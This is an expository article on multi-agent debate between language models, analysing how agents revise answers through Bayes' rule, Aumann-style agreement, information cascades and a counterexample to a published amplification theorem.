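# Multi-agent debate between language models as repeated Bayesian updating

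## How language models debate, and how Bayes' rule describes it

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The models, called agents, may be copies of one model (a homogeneous group) or different models (a heterogeneous one). The aim is to get a better answer than one model gives alone, without further training. Researchers disagree about whether reading and revising achieves this, or whether a simple vote among the agents would do as well. Much of the disagreement involves probability theory. In one family of theories, each answer an agent reads is noisy evidence about the right answer, and in each round the agents apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

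AI researchers also use "debate" to mean a method of oversight, in which models argue before a judge who may be unable to check the answers without help. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this from debate that generates answers.

### The protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out what became the standard protocol, which dates from 2023:

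1. Each agent answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program running the debate pastes each agent's response into the prompts of its peers (the other agents), with an instruction to use "the opinion of other agents as additional advice" and give an updated response.
3. All agents revise at the same time, so each one reads what its peers wrote in the previous round. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat for as many rounds as the experimenter chooses.
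4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the group's answer is the one that most of them give.

In one of their examples, two agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 595, which is correct, and the other answers 225. After reading its peer's response, the second agent corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it answers 595. A change of answer between rounds is called a flip, and this agent flips twice, first to another wrong answer and then to the right one.

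Later experiments vary the details. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) also shows each agent its own previous response, and has a model summarise the peers' responses when they are too long for the prompt. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the group as a graph whose edges determine whose responses each agent reads. In the standard case, each agent reads the responses of all the others. This takes much more compute as agents are added, because the number of responses pasted into prompts grows with the square of the number of agents.

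The natural baseline for debate is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of the agents' first, independent answers. Voting alone can help a good deal. If agents err independently on a two-option question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 65% of the time and the majority of five 68%. Choi and colleagues prove that, with more options, voting in a large group of identical, independent agents still helps if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, even when that probability is below 50%. Their simplest guarantee requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up. With four options and a gap of ten percentage points, that means over 400 agents, so they also derive a sharper result for the small groups used in practice.

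Debate is sometimes more accurate than a majority vote and sometimes less, and a theory of debate has to explain both outcomes. Du and colleagues ran two rounds of debate between three copies of GPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 75.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, though the margins of error were nearly as large as the gain from vote to debate. Wynn and colleagues tested ten different line-ups of three smaller models. On common-sense questions, the vote after debate was less accurate than the vote before it in all ten line-ups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It was less accurate in seven line-ups on a broad test of academic knowledge, and in four on grade-school mathematics.

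### Answers as evidence

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. If it gets the same prompt a hundred times, it might answer "595" seventy times and something else the other thirty. The probabilities of its possible answers are the agent's answer distribution. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate this distribution in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* by sampling an agent repeatedly on one question and one set of peer responses and counting the final answers.

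Bayesian accounts treat an agent's answer distribution as its degrees of belief about the right answer, called the latent answer because no agent observes it. The responses that agents exchange are evidence about the latent answer. A model that gives an answer 70% of the time need not be right in 70% of such cases, so treating the distribution as belief is an assumption, but it makes the agent's belief measurable.

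Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. An agent that gives answer A a probability of 70% has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. When the agent reads something, the rule is

odds after reading = odds before reading × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if A is right than if A is wrong. Suppose there are two options and a peer is right 60% of the time whichever option is correct. If the peer answers A, the factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If it answers B, the factor is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A peer that is right half the time has a factor of 1, and reading it should change nothing.

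With several peers, the factors multiply only if the responses are conditionally independent, meaning that once the latent answer is fixed, one response gives no further information about another. The peers may still agree often, because their responses all depend on the same latent answer, but the assumption rules out agreement for any other reason, such as a shared misconception. Copies of one model can violate this assumption even though they answer separately in the first round. If the model has a settled misconception about a question, all of its copies are likely to repeat it.

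Some theories put a latent concept in place of the latent answer, meaning an unobserved interpretation of the task that generates both the question and the responses. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, state the assumption in that form. Write θ for the concept, x for the question, Z for all the responses so far and z for an agent's next response. Then

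P(z | θ, x, Z) = P(z | θ)

The question and the earlier responses affect an agent's next response only by changing the weight of each concept. That weight is the product of the concept's prior probability, the probability of the question under it and the probability of each peer's response under it. The agent draws its next response from the mixture of concepts with these weights. The peers' probabilities are multiplied together as evidence, as before.

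### A worked example

For example, an agent is 70% sure of answer A on a two-option question. It then reads the answers of three independent peers, each right 60% of the time. Two chose A and one chose B. The agent multiplies its odds on A by 1.5 for each vote for A and by 0.67 for the vote for B. The vote for B cancels one of the votes for A, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, from 7:3 to 7:2, and the agent should now be 78% sure of A.

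Suppose that one of the two agreeing peers copied the other. Their answers then count as one piece of evidence, with a single factor of 1.5, which the dissenting peer cancels exactly, so the agent should stay at 70%. If it does not notice the copying and moves to 78%, it double counts by treating the copied answer as new evidence. The same mistake can happen over time. If the next prompt repeated the same three answers and the agent counted them again, its odds would rise to 5.25:1, or 84%, without any new information.

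This worry applies in practice because from the second round onwards, every agent has read its peers' earlier answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which covers three open-weight models (ones whose parameters are public) and a benchmark of 2,400 questions, cautions that agreement after debate "need not reflect independent corroboration". It compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On the non-numeric questions with a reference answer, debate was slightly more accurate than the initial majority vote. But it also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone, so someone who took unanimity as strong evidence would be misled more often after a debate.

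Using two options keeps the arithmetic simple but understates how informative a peer can be. With five options, a peer that is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly picks each wrong answer 10% of the time. Its vote for A then multiplies the odds of A against any other option by 6.

### The log-odds identity

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Qiao and colleagues use this to describe a whole debate from the point of view of one agent. Let h be 1 if the agent's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let c be everything the agent has read from its peers, and write O for the odds that h is 1. Their lemma is

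log O(h | x, c) = log O(h | x) + log B(c)

where B(c) = P(c | h = 1, x) / P(c | h = 0, x) is the Bayes factor of what the agent read. The log-odds of a correct answer after debate equal the log-odds before it plus the log Bayes factor of the peers' responses. The proof takes a few lines: write out Bayes' rule for h = 1 and for h = 0, divide one by the other so that the overall probability of c cancels, and take logarithms.

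A positive log Bayes factor raises an agent's chance of answering correctly and may flip a wrong answer to a right one, while a negative factor may do the reverse. Wynn and colleagues report that flips from right to wrong happen frequently when models read their peers' reasoning. The factor does not fully determine whether an answer flips, though. An agent whose chance of being right rises from 10% to 25% has received a positive factor but will still usually answer wrongly, and an answer can also flip by chance with no factor at all. Because h records only whether an answer is right, it does not capture flips from one wrong answer to another, such as the one from 225 to 560 gems.

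The identity doesn't by itself explain why debate works or fails, because it can describe any change between two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If an agent's accuracy on a question rises from 60% to 80% over a debate, the log Bayes factor is +0.98, and if accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the log Bayes factor is −0.98. No result could contradict the identity, so it can't be used to predict results until someone specifies the likelihoods P(c | h, x) independently of the outcome.

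A factor inferred from the change in accuracy also reflects influences other than evidence. Qian notes that an answer can change simply because the model is asked again. Du and colleagues could lengthen or shorten a debate by rewording the prompt so that agents trusted their own answers more or less. Qiao and colleagues themselves interpret a negative factor as "misleading or poorly utilized evidence". These are different problems, because misleading evidence can lead even a perfect reasoner to a wrong answer, while poor use of evidence points to a fault in the agent.

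One could get a prediction from the Bayesian formulation by measuring, on other questions, how often the peers are right and how often they make the same mistake. These rates would give the factor by which the peers' answers should change the agent's belief, which could be compared with how much the belief actually changes. Qiao and colleagues offer the formulation as a conceptual framework, then turn to splitting the group's uncertainty into disagreement between agents and instability within each agent, and use that split to guide how they train models.

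### What an agent can expect from reading

Whatever the likelihoods are, Bayes' rule requires that the confidence an agent expects to have after reading a peer, on average, equal its current confidence. If it expected to end up more confident, it should have been more confident already. For example, the agent that is 70% sure of A might read one peer that is right 60% of the time. By the agent's own estimate, the chance that the peer will answer A is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. That answer would raise the agent's confidence to 78%, and the other answer, which has a 46% chance, would lower it to 61%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 70%.

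A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which goes up and down but does not change on average.

Evidence can still be useful on average, because the 70% is an average over the agent's own uncertainty about whether A is right. If A is right, the peer answers A 60% of the time and the agent's expected confidence in A rises to 71%. If A is wrong, that confidence falls to just under 68%. Whether debate leaves beliefs unchanged on average therefore depends on which cases the average includes, and Bayes' rule alone doesn't show that belief in the correct answer has no upward drift.

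Four views of debate build on this material or react against it. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* takes the hopeful view and proves that debate amplifies correctness compared with combining the answers of agents that never interact. *Multi-LLM Debate* finds herding, in which agents with similar abilities or similar responses converge on the majority's opinion. Choi and colleagues derive a martingale in which an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so essentially all the benefit comes from the vote. Critics doubt that language models update as Bayesians at all, and there are rival models, such as the one in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), where a hidden anchor pulls each agent's opinion towards a prior that does not depend on its neighbours.

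## What ideal Bayesian reasoners do when they exchange opinions

All four views are about what language models gain, or fail to gain, from reading one another's answers. To judge these views, it helps to know what ideal Bayesian reasoners would gain in the same position. Economists and game theorists have studied this since the 1970s. They found that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions end up agreeing, but they sometimes agree on something false or leave part of their evidence unused.

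### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and have not shown it to each other.

Both conditions are demanding. A common prior means that the two people agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world before either learned anything, so any disagreement now must come from different information. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

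Aumann represents a person's information by dividing the possible states into cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within it apart. Aumann's proof uses the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two people. This set consists of whole cells of the first person's information. In each cell, the first person gives the event the same probability, q₁, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The event's probability given the whole set is an average of its probabilities in the cells, so it is also q₁. The set also consists of whole cells of the second person's information, and the same argument gives q₂. The event can have only one probability given the set, so q₁ = q₂.

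Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which the event occurs in states 1 and 4 and the true state is 1. One person, Ann, can tell only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The other, Ben, can tell only whether it is 4. Ann therefore gives the event a probability of 1/2, and Ben gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Ben can't rule out state 3, in which Ann could not have worked out his. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

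If Ben now announces his 1/3, Ann learns nothing about the state, but the announcement publicly rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Ann would now give the event probability 0. So when she repeats her 1/2, Ben can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities, which might count as evidence against common priors. He thought this evidence was inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in calculation. Language models could disagree for either reason, since different models may have different priors, and even copies of one model may fail to calculate as Bayes' rule requires.

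### What an announcement conveys

The theorem gives conditions under which people must agree, but it doesn't describe how they reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process. Two people with a common prior, whose information partitions have finitely many cells, take turns announcing their probabilities for an event and revise them after each announcement. They agree after finitely many steps.

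Liang's lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrate the process with nine equally likely states. Bob learns which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Carly learns which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. They discuss the event that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so the event has not occurred. If they take turns, with Bob first, the exchange runs as follows.

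| Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where Bob would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where Carly would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 4, where Bob would now have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Carly: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob's second announcement repeats his first, but it changes Carly's estimate. If Bob's group had been {4,5,6}, he would have ruled out every state except 4 when Carly announced 1/2, and he would have become certain of the event. Because he stays at 1/3, his group must be {1,2,3}.

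Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) state this as a general rule in *Rational Dialogues*. On hearing a probability, the listener keeps only those states in which the speaker would have announced exactly that number. Nothing in the rule moves the two estimates closer together, and Carly's 1/2 does not in itself raise Bob's estimate. The agents are working out what the other must have observed and, as Dai (2009) writes in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, "aren't just moving closer to each other's beliefs". An agent that averages its estimate with those of its peers, or adopts the majority view, may also reach agreement, but by a different process.

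Liang has Bob and Carly announce their opinions at the same time, as debating models do. They begin with 1/3 and 1/2, repeat those figures in the next round, and then agree on 1/3. The repeated round looks uneventful to an onlooker, but it is what allows them to agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people can repeat their opinions like this for any number of steps before agreeing. A rule that ends a debate as soon as the answers stop changing could therefore stop ideal reasoners too early.

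In their later paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two perfect Bayesians with some common prior and some private information. For example, both might stay at 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then jump to 3/4. The only restriction is that when one announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. So if an agent changes its mind for no visible reason in a single transcript, that is weak evidence that the agent isn't Bayesian. A critic needs to know what information the agents had, or to look at averages over many questions.

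### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Bob and Carly reach the same opinion they would have reached by telling each other their groups. That doesn't always happen. In another of Liang's examples, there are four equally likely states, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. Ann knows whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Ben knows whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. The true state is 1. Both give the event a probability of 1/2, as they would in any state, so their announcements carry no information and they agree at once. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have known that the state was 1 and the event was certain.

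Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe such cases as rare, because for almost all priors the first exchange of probabilities reveals everything relevant. If we change the example slightly, so that state 1 has a probability of 26%, states 2 and 3 have 25% each and state 4 has 24%, Ann announces 51.0% when she knows the state is 1 or 2, and 49.0% when she knows it is 3 or 4. Her announcement therefore reveals which pair contains the true state.

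This reassurance does not carry over well to debate between language models, which usually exchange answers instead of exact probabilities. "The answer is A" could come from an agent that is 51% sure or one that is 99% sure. Even agents that report the same exact probability can have different amounts of evidence. In Aumann's example, people estimate the chance that a coin will land heads, starting with no idea of its bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads puts the chance at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses.

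Debating models have one advantage over Aumann's reasoners, because the standard protocol shares each agent's written reasoning as well as its answer. If that reasoning contains the considerations that led to the answer, the agents can pool evidence directly. Dai thinks pooling evidence directly would be much easier for people than inferring it from probabilities, since one error in the chain of inferences ruins the process.

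Even when reasoners pool all their information, they may move away from the truth. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also titled *Agreeing to Disagree*, describe two scientists who initially give a false proposition a probability of 75%. Each runs a different experiment, and one then puts the probability at 86% and the other at 71%. They exchange estimates and move to 78% and 88%, and after another exchange both settle on 78%. They would have reached the same figure by sharing their experimental results, and it is further from the truth than their initial 75%. Neither scientist has made a mistake, so a debate can leave perfect reasoners further from the truth on one question than when they started.

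### When one exchange is enough

The simplest model of ideal debate has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each agent receives one private signal that points to one of the answers, and the signals are conditionally independent given the correct answer. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies this model on networks, where each agent sees only its neighbours' answers.

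An agent's first answer simply repeats its signal, so anyone who reads the answer knows the signal. In the second round, the agent adds up the log-likelihood ratios (the logarithms of the Bayes factors) of its own signal and its neighbours' signals, and answers according to the sign of

ℓ(own signal) + Σ ℓ(neighbour's signal)

If every agent reads every other agent's message, as in the standard protocol, they all now have the same information. They therefore hold the same belief and give the same answer, and later rounds can't add any information.

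When the agents are equally reliable, that common answer is the majority vote of the first answers. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, one exchange raises each agent's accuracy to 68%, the same as the five-agent vote. All the improvement comes in that one exchange, and the group does no better than it would by voting. An ideal group can beat the vote if its members differ in reliability and know it. With one agent that is right 80% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, ideal reasoners follow the better agent and are right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple vote.

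An agent's first answer reveals its signal only if the answer depends on the signal. Suppose the agents begin 90% sure of A and each has a signal that is right 70% of the time. One signal for B lowers an agent's confidence in A to 79%, so it still answers A. Every agent therefore answers A whatever its signal, nobody learns anything, and the same thing happens in every later round. If five agents all had signals for B, pooling those signals would give B a probability of 88%, yet the group would still unanimously answer A.

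Further rounds can help when signals vary in strength. Suppose two options are equally likely at first, and each of two agents is equally likely to have a weak signal, which is right 60% of the time, or a strong one, which is right 90% of the time. One agent answers A and the other answers B. Neither knows how strong the other's signal is, so each treats the other's answer as evidence that is right 75% of the time. An agent with a weak signal therefore switches, and one with a strong signal keeps its answer, so the second answers reveal how strong the signals were. If the agent that answered A keeps its answer and the other switches, both can conclude that A is 86% likely. An ideal reasoner's refusal to switch is evidence for its answer, provided its peers can expect it to switch when its signal is weak.

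### Answering in sequence

Independent first answers matter a great deal in these examples. When each agent reads the earlier answers before giving its own, ideal reasoners can throw away nearly all their evidence. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) published models of this kind. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) contrast such models of "rational herding", where each agent acts only once, with their own model, where agents act repeatedly.

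Suppose two options are equally likely at first, each agent's signal is right 70% of the time, and agents break ties by following their own signals. The first agent answers with its signal, and so does the second, because a conflicting signal would only produce a tie. If both answer A, the third agent knows that both their signals pointed to A. It answers A even if its own signal points to B, because two of the three signals still favor A. Its answer therefore conveys nothing about its signal. The fourth agent knows only the first two signals and its own, so it also answers A, as does every later agent. Economists call this an information cascade.

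The first two agents are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and both right with probability 0.49. In the remaining cases they disagree, their answers cancel, and the next two agents start afresh. The probability that a long line of agents ends in a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

A thousand agents answering in sequence do about as well as a majority vote of five, although a majority vote among all thousand would almost never be wrong.

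Agents in a cascade know that answers after the first decisive pair carry no information, so their confidence stops growing. An agent that counted each new answer as a new signal would be double counting. The loss of information comes from the format, which hides everybody's later signals, rather than from errors in the agents' reasoning. In the standard protocol, a cascade can't begin in the first round because all the agents answer before reading anything, but it can in variants where agents speak in turn.

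### Rational groupthink

Agents who answer simultaneously can still get stuck later if they keep receiving private evidence. Harel and colleagues consider a group of perfect Bayesians who each aim only to be right in the current period. In each period, every agent gets a new private signal, gives an answer, and then sees everyone else's answer.

For an agent working alone, the chance of a wrong answer after t periods shrinks roughly as e^(−rt), where the rate r depends on the quality of the signals. If n agents shared their signals, the chance would shrink as e^(−nrt). But if they share only their answers and the signals follow a normal distribution, the chance can't shrink faster than e^(−4rt), however large the group. Even a million such agents would therefore do worse in the long run than four who share their signals.

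The cause is an early consensus. Once everyone has given the same answer, an agent needs unusually strong private evidence to depart from it. Each further period without a dissenter makes it a little more likely that nobody has such evidence, so an agent then needs even stronger evidence to dissent. Harel and colleagues prove that if the whole group keeps giving the wrong answer for long enough, then almost certainly every agent's private signals point to the right one. The agents ignore their own evidence because of what they infer from the others' agreement, not because they wish to conform.

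In another theorem, Harel and colleagues make each signal weaker as the group grows, so that the group's total information per period stays fixed. For any given number of periods, the probability that everyone follows the first-period majority throughout approaches 1 as the number of agents increases. In their example, that majority is right at most about 84% of the time. If the agents pooled their signals instead, they would be right 98% of the time by the fourth period.

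How far this applies to language models depends on whether further reasoning counts as new evidence. A debating model receives no new facts between rounds, but it may find a new argument or spot an error. If that counts as evidence, the agents would do better to share their new reasoning as well as their answers. Otherwise, they gain little new evidence that a consensus could hide.

### The difficulty of the calculation

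Ideal reasoners in these models must infer from each answer what its author has seen. This inference quickly becomes very hard in a network where agents see only some of the others. After the first exchange, a neighbour's answer depends on the answers of its own neighbours, who may also have influenced other answers the agent has read, so the agent can no longer add up a separate term for each answer.

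Hązła and colleagues prove that the calculation is NP-hard by the third round of answers. A fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as scheduling puzzles, for which none are known. Over more rounds the calculation becomes PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding the winner of many two-player games under perfect play. Approximation does not help, because it is just as hard to tell whether an agent should be almost certain of one answer or almost certain of the other. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017), shows that the problem remains NP-hard when agents reveal their full probabilities.

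These worst-case results don't apply to a group in which everyone sees everyone. The 2017 paper gives a method that runs in a reasonable time on transitive networks, where an agent that sees a peer also sees everyone that peer sees. The standard debate protocol meets this condition. Designs that save computation by letting each agent read only a few others generally don't, so although their prompts are shorter, the ideal response can be far harder to compute. A language model given such a prompt will have to use some shortcut, even if it approximates Bayes' rule well in simpler settings.

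### Two meanings of "expected belief"

Theories of debate often concern how beliefs change on average. The earlier example of an agent 70% sure of A had two such averages. The agent's expected confidence in A stayed at 70% when calculated from its own probabilities, but rose when calculated on the assumption that A was right.

An agent might consider options A and B equally likely, then read the answer of one peer that is right 60% of the time. Its confidence in A will move to 60% or 40%, and before reading the answer it expects that confidence to average 50%. If A is right, the average is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%, a gain of 2 percentage points.

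The same thing holds in general. Let p be the agent's probability for A before reading and q its probability afterwards. Let V be the variance of q by the agent's own lights, which measures how much reading is likely to move it. Then

- by the agent's own lights, the expected value of q is p
- given that A is right, the expected value of q is p + V/p
- given that A is wrong, the expected value of q is p − V/(1 − p)

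The second line follows from Bayes' rule. If A is right, each possible piece of evidence is q/p times as likely as the agent expected. Weighting q by this ratio makes its average (p² + V)/p, because the average of q² is p² + V. The rise is therefore V/p, which is two percentage points in the example, where V is 0.01 and p is 0.5. It is zero only if the evidence is uninformative.

An ideal agent's belief in a fixed option is thus a martingale under its own probabilities. Given which option is right, its belief in that option is a submartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is at least its present value. Even without knowing whether A or B is right, the agent expects the probability it gives to the right one to rise, although it expects no change in its confidence in A or in B.

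Bonanno and Nehring's scientists fit this pattern despite their bad luck. They reached 78% in one of the three possible states in which the proposition is false. Their final probability would average 36% over those three states and 88% over the states in which the proposition is true. The overall average is 75%, the probability they started with.

An agent's accuracy can differ from its belief in the truth, depending on how it chooses its answer. After reading its peer's opinion, the agent that began at 50% would be right 60% of the time if it always gave the option it thought more likely, but only 52% of the time if it picked an answer at random according to its beliefs. Because language models sample their answers, the 52% figure may better predict the accuracy of a single response.

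### What this means for the log-odds identity

The identity of Qiao and colleagues concerns h, which is 1 if the agent's answer is right, and c, everything the agent has read. If a single joint distribution covers both, averaging over everything the agent might read gives

Σ P(c | x) P(h = 1 | x, c) = P(h = 1 | x)

where the sum runs over all possible values of c. Read literally, then, the identity rules out any average gain in accuracy as long as the responses turn up as often as P(c | x) implies. For accuracy to rise on average, favourable responses must turn up more often than that. The agent has to read something better than it expected.

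In the example, a favourable response raises the agent's belief in the right answer from 50% to 60%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40%. The agent considers the two equally likely. If favourable responses actually arrive 60% of the time, its average belief rises to 52%, and if they arrive 80% of the time, it rises to 56%. If they arrive only 40% of the time, it falls to 48%.

This is compatible with the gain that ideal reasoners make given the truth. The agent expects an even split because it doesn't know which option is right. On any actual question one option is right, and a peer that is right 60% of the time will favour it 60% of the time. So whether a Bayesian theory of debate predicts rising or flat accuracy depends on what it assumes about the source of the responses. Choi and colleagues derive their martingale from an urn model, which makes its own assumptions about that source.

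A fall in accuracy across many questions is harder to reconcile with ideal reasoning. An ideal agent that has read every first answer could always adopt the most common one, so it will be at least as accurate on average as the majority vote if it judges its peers' reliability correctly and gives the answer it thinks is most likely. If each ideal agent starts with one binary signal, they also end up unanimous, so a vote taken after debate can't be less accurate on average than the vote before it. Yet on common-sense questions, the vote became less accurate after debate in all ten of Wynn and colleagues' line-ups. The models may have misjudged how reliable their peers were, drawn the wrong conclusions from what they read, or failed to give the answer they thought was most likely.

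## The view that debate moves models towards the right answer

Ideal reasoners who read every first answer do at least as well as a majority vote, but often no better. The most optimistic theory of debate between language models comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, by Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025). The paper offers a proof that debate beats a majority vote if at least one agent starts out reasoning correctly and some further assumptions hold. The proof relies on a formula from *Multi-LLM Debate*, by Estornell and Liu (2024), who use the same formula to explain herding.

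### The latent-concept model

The formula comes from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If a prompt gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) supposes that a hidden concept generates each document a model learns from. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept, and it does the same with the examples in a prompt. Each example multiplies a concept's weight by the example's probability under that concept. Xie and colleagues prove, for an artificial language, that the right concept eventually outweighs the rest if the examples are informative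 enough to overcome the prompt's unnatural format.

Estornell and Liu put the agents' responses in the place of the examples. A concept can be an interpretation of the question, a method such as multiplication, or a piece of knowledge, such as the film scene that a question is about. As before, θ is a concept, x the question, Z the previous round's responses and z an agent's next response. The derivation has three steps:

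1. The probability of z is an average over concepts: P(z | x, Z) = Σ P(z | θ, x, Z) × P(θ | x, Z).
2. By the assumption introduced earlier, P(z | θ, x, Z) is simply P(z | θ).
3. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | x, Z) is proportional to P(θ) × P(x, Z | θ). If the responses are conditionally independent, P(x, Z | θ) is P(x | θ) times the probability of each response under θ.

Together these give

P(z | x, Z) ∝ Σ P(z | θ) × P(θ) × P(x | θ) × Π P(zⱼ | θ)

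where the sum runs over concepts and the product over the responses zⱼ in Z. The first factor is the chance that the agent writes z when it has concept θ in mind. The other three make up the concept's weight: its prior, its fit to the task and the combined likelihood of the responses. A question about a diagnosis, for example, fits a medical concept better than a legal one. Estornell and Liu call the last factor the "skew" caused by other agents. Without it, the formula describes an agent answering alone.

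All of these probabilities are the reading agent's own. It evaluates a peer's response by how likely it would be to write that response itself under each concept. Hu and colleagues state the same formula, but their proofs use the probabilities of the agent that wrote the response. The two versions are equivalent when the agents are copies of one model. When the models differ, the proofs assume that the reading agent has accurate probabilities for each peer's responses.

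The product also includes the agent's own previous response. That response gives the agent no new information, so the formula counts the same evidence twice.

In the theory of in-context learning, the examples are independent draws from the true concept, but in the first round of debate a peer has seen only the question, which the reader has seen too. If the peer is a copy of the reader, its response depends only on the question and on chance, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it about the true concept. The response can still help a reader that has not worked out everything the question implies, and a different model may have information the reader lacks. But the formula treats every response as if it were drawn from the true concept. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which adopts the same model, acknowledges another idealisation. Responses count only as evidence about the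 concept, whereas a language model's output depends directly on the words in its prompt.

### The assumptions and the theorems

Hu and colleagues are interested in models that act as judges, for example by deciding which of two answers to a question is better. They call the concept that generated the question and its correct answer the true concept, and they make five main assumptions:

- An agent is more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other.
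- The question is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- Every concept has a positive prior, so no agent rules out the truth in advance.
- Responses are conditionally independent given the concept.
- At least one first response is "strongly consistent" with the true concept, meaning that it is more probable under that concept than under any other.

Yoa and colleagues call such a response a correct seed. A correct seed can differ from a correct answer, because an agent can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or reason well and make a mistake at the end.

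Seeds should be common. If each of seven agents independently has a 30% chance of producing one, the group has at least one 92% of the time. In many of those cases most of the agents will be wrong, and debate can help most in these cases. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the term "recoverable headroom" for questions on which some agent proposes the right answer but the majority vote picks a wrong one.

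According to the amplification theorem, agents who read a set of responses with at least one strongly consistent response will be more accurate in the next round, on average, than agents who read a set with none. According to the majority-vote theorem, the outcome of the debate is more likely to be right than the majority vote of the first responses. Hu and colleagues conclude that "even a single correct reasoning path can guide other agents".

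The assumption about the question's fit limits the theorems to questions on which no agent is misled by a misconception. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a false concept that a model treats as a better explanation than the true concept for more than half of the questions on some topic. The theorems therefore don't cover the cases in which Estornell and Liu expect debate to do the most harm.

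The first assumption and the formula also limit how accurate debate can make an agent. Even an agent that is certain of the true concept answers correctly only as often as that concept produces the right answer. If a model that fully understands a problem makes an arithmetic slip 20% of the time, no amount of debate can raise its own accuracy above 80%. Debate can correct the model's misunderstandings, but it can't correct these slips unless the concept is so specific that it includes the calculation itself. Otherwise, removing them is left to the final vote.

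### A good response in bad company

The amplification theorem is false as stated. Suppose there are only two concepts, one true and one erroneous, and two sets of three responses. In set A, one response favours the true concept by 3 to 1, and the other two favour the error by 4 to 1. In set B, all three favour the error, but only by 1.1 to 1. The agents give the concepts equal priors, the question itself favours the true concept by 2 to 1, and agents are right 90% of the time under the true concept and 20% of the time under the error.

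| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the true concept from the responses alone | 3 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.19 | (1/1.1)³ = 0.75 |
| Odds after including the question | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| Belief in the true concept | 27% | 60% |
| Accuracy in the next round | 39% | 62% |

Every assumption of the theorem holds, yet set A, which contains the good response, does much worse. Changing the priors would multiply both sets' odds by the same number, so set A's odds would always be lower.

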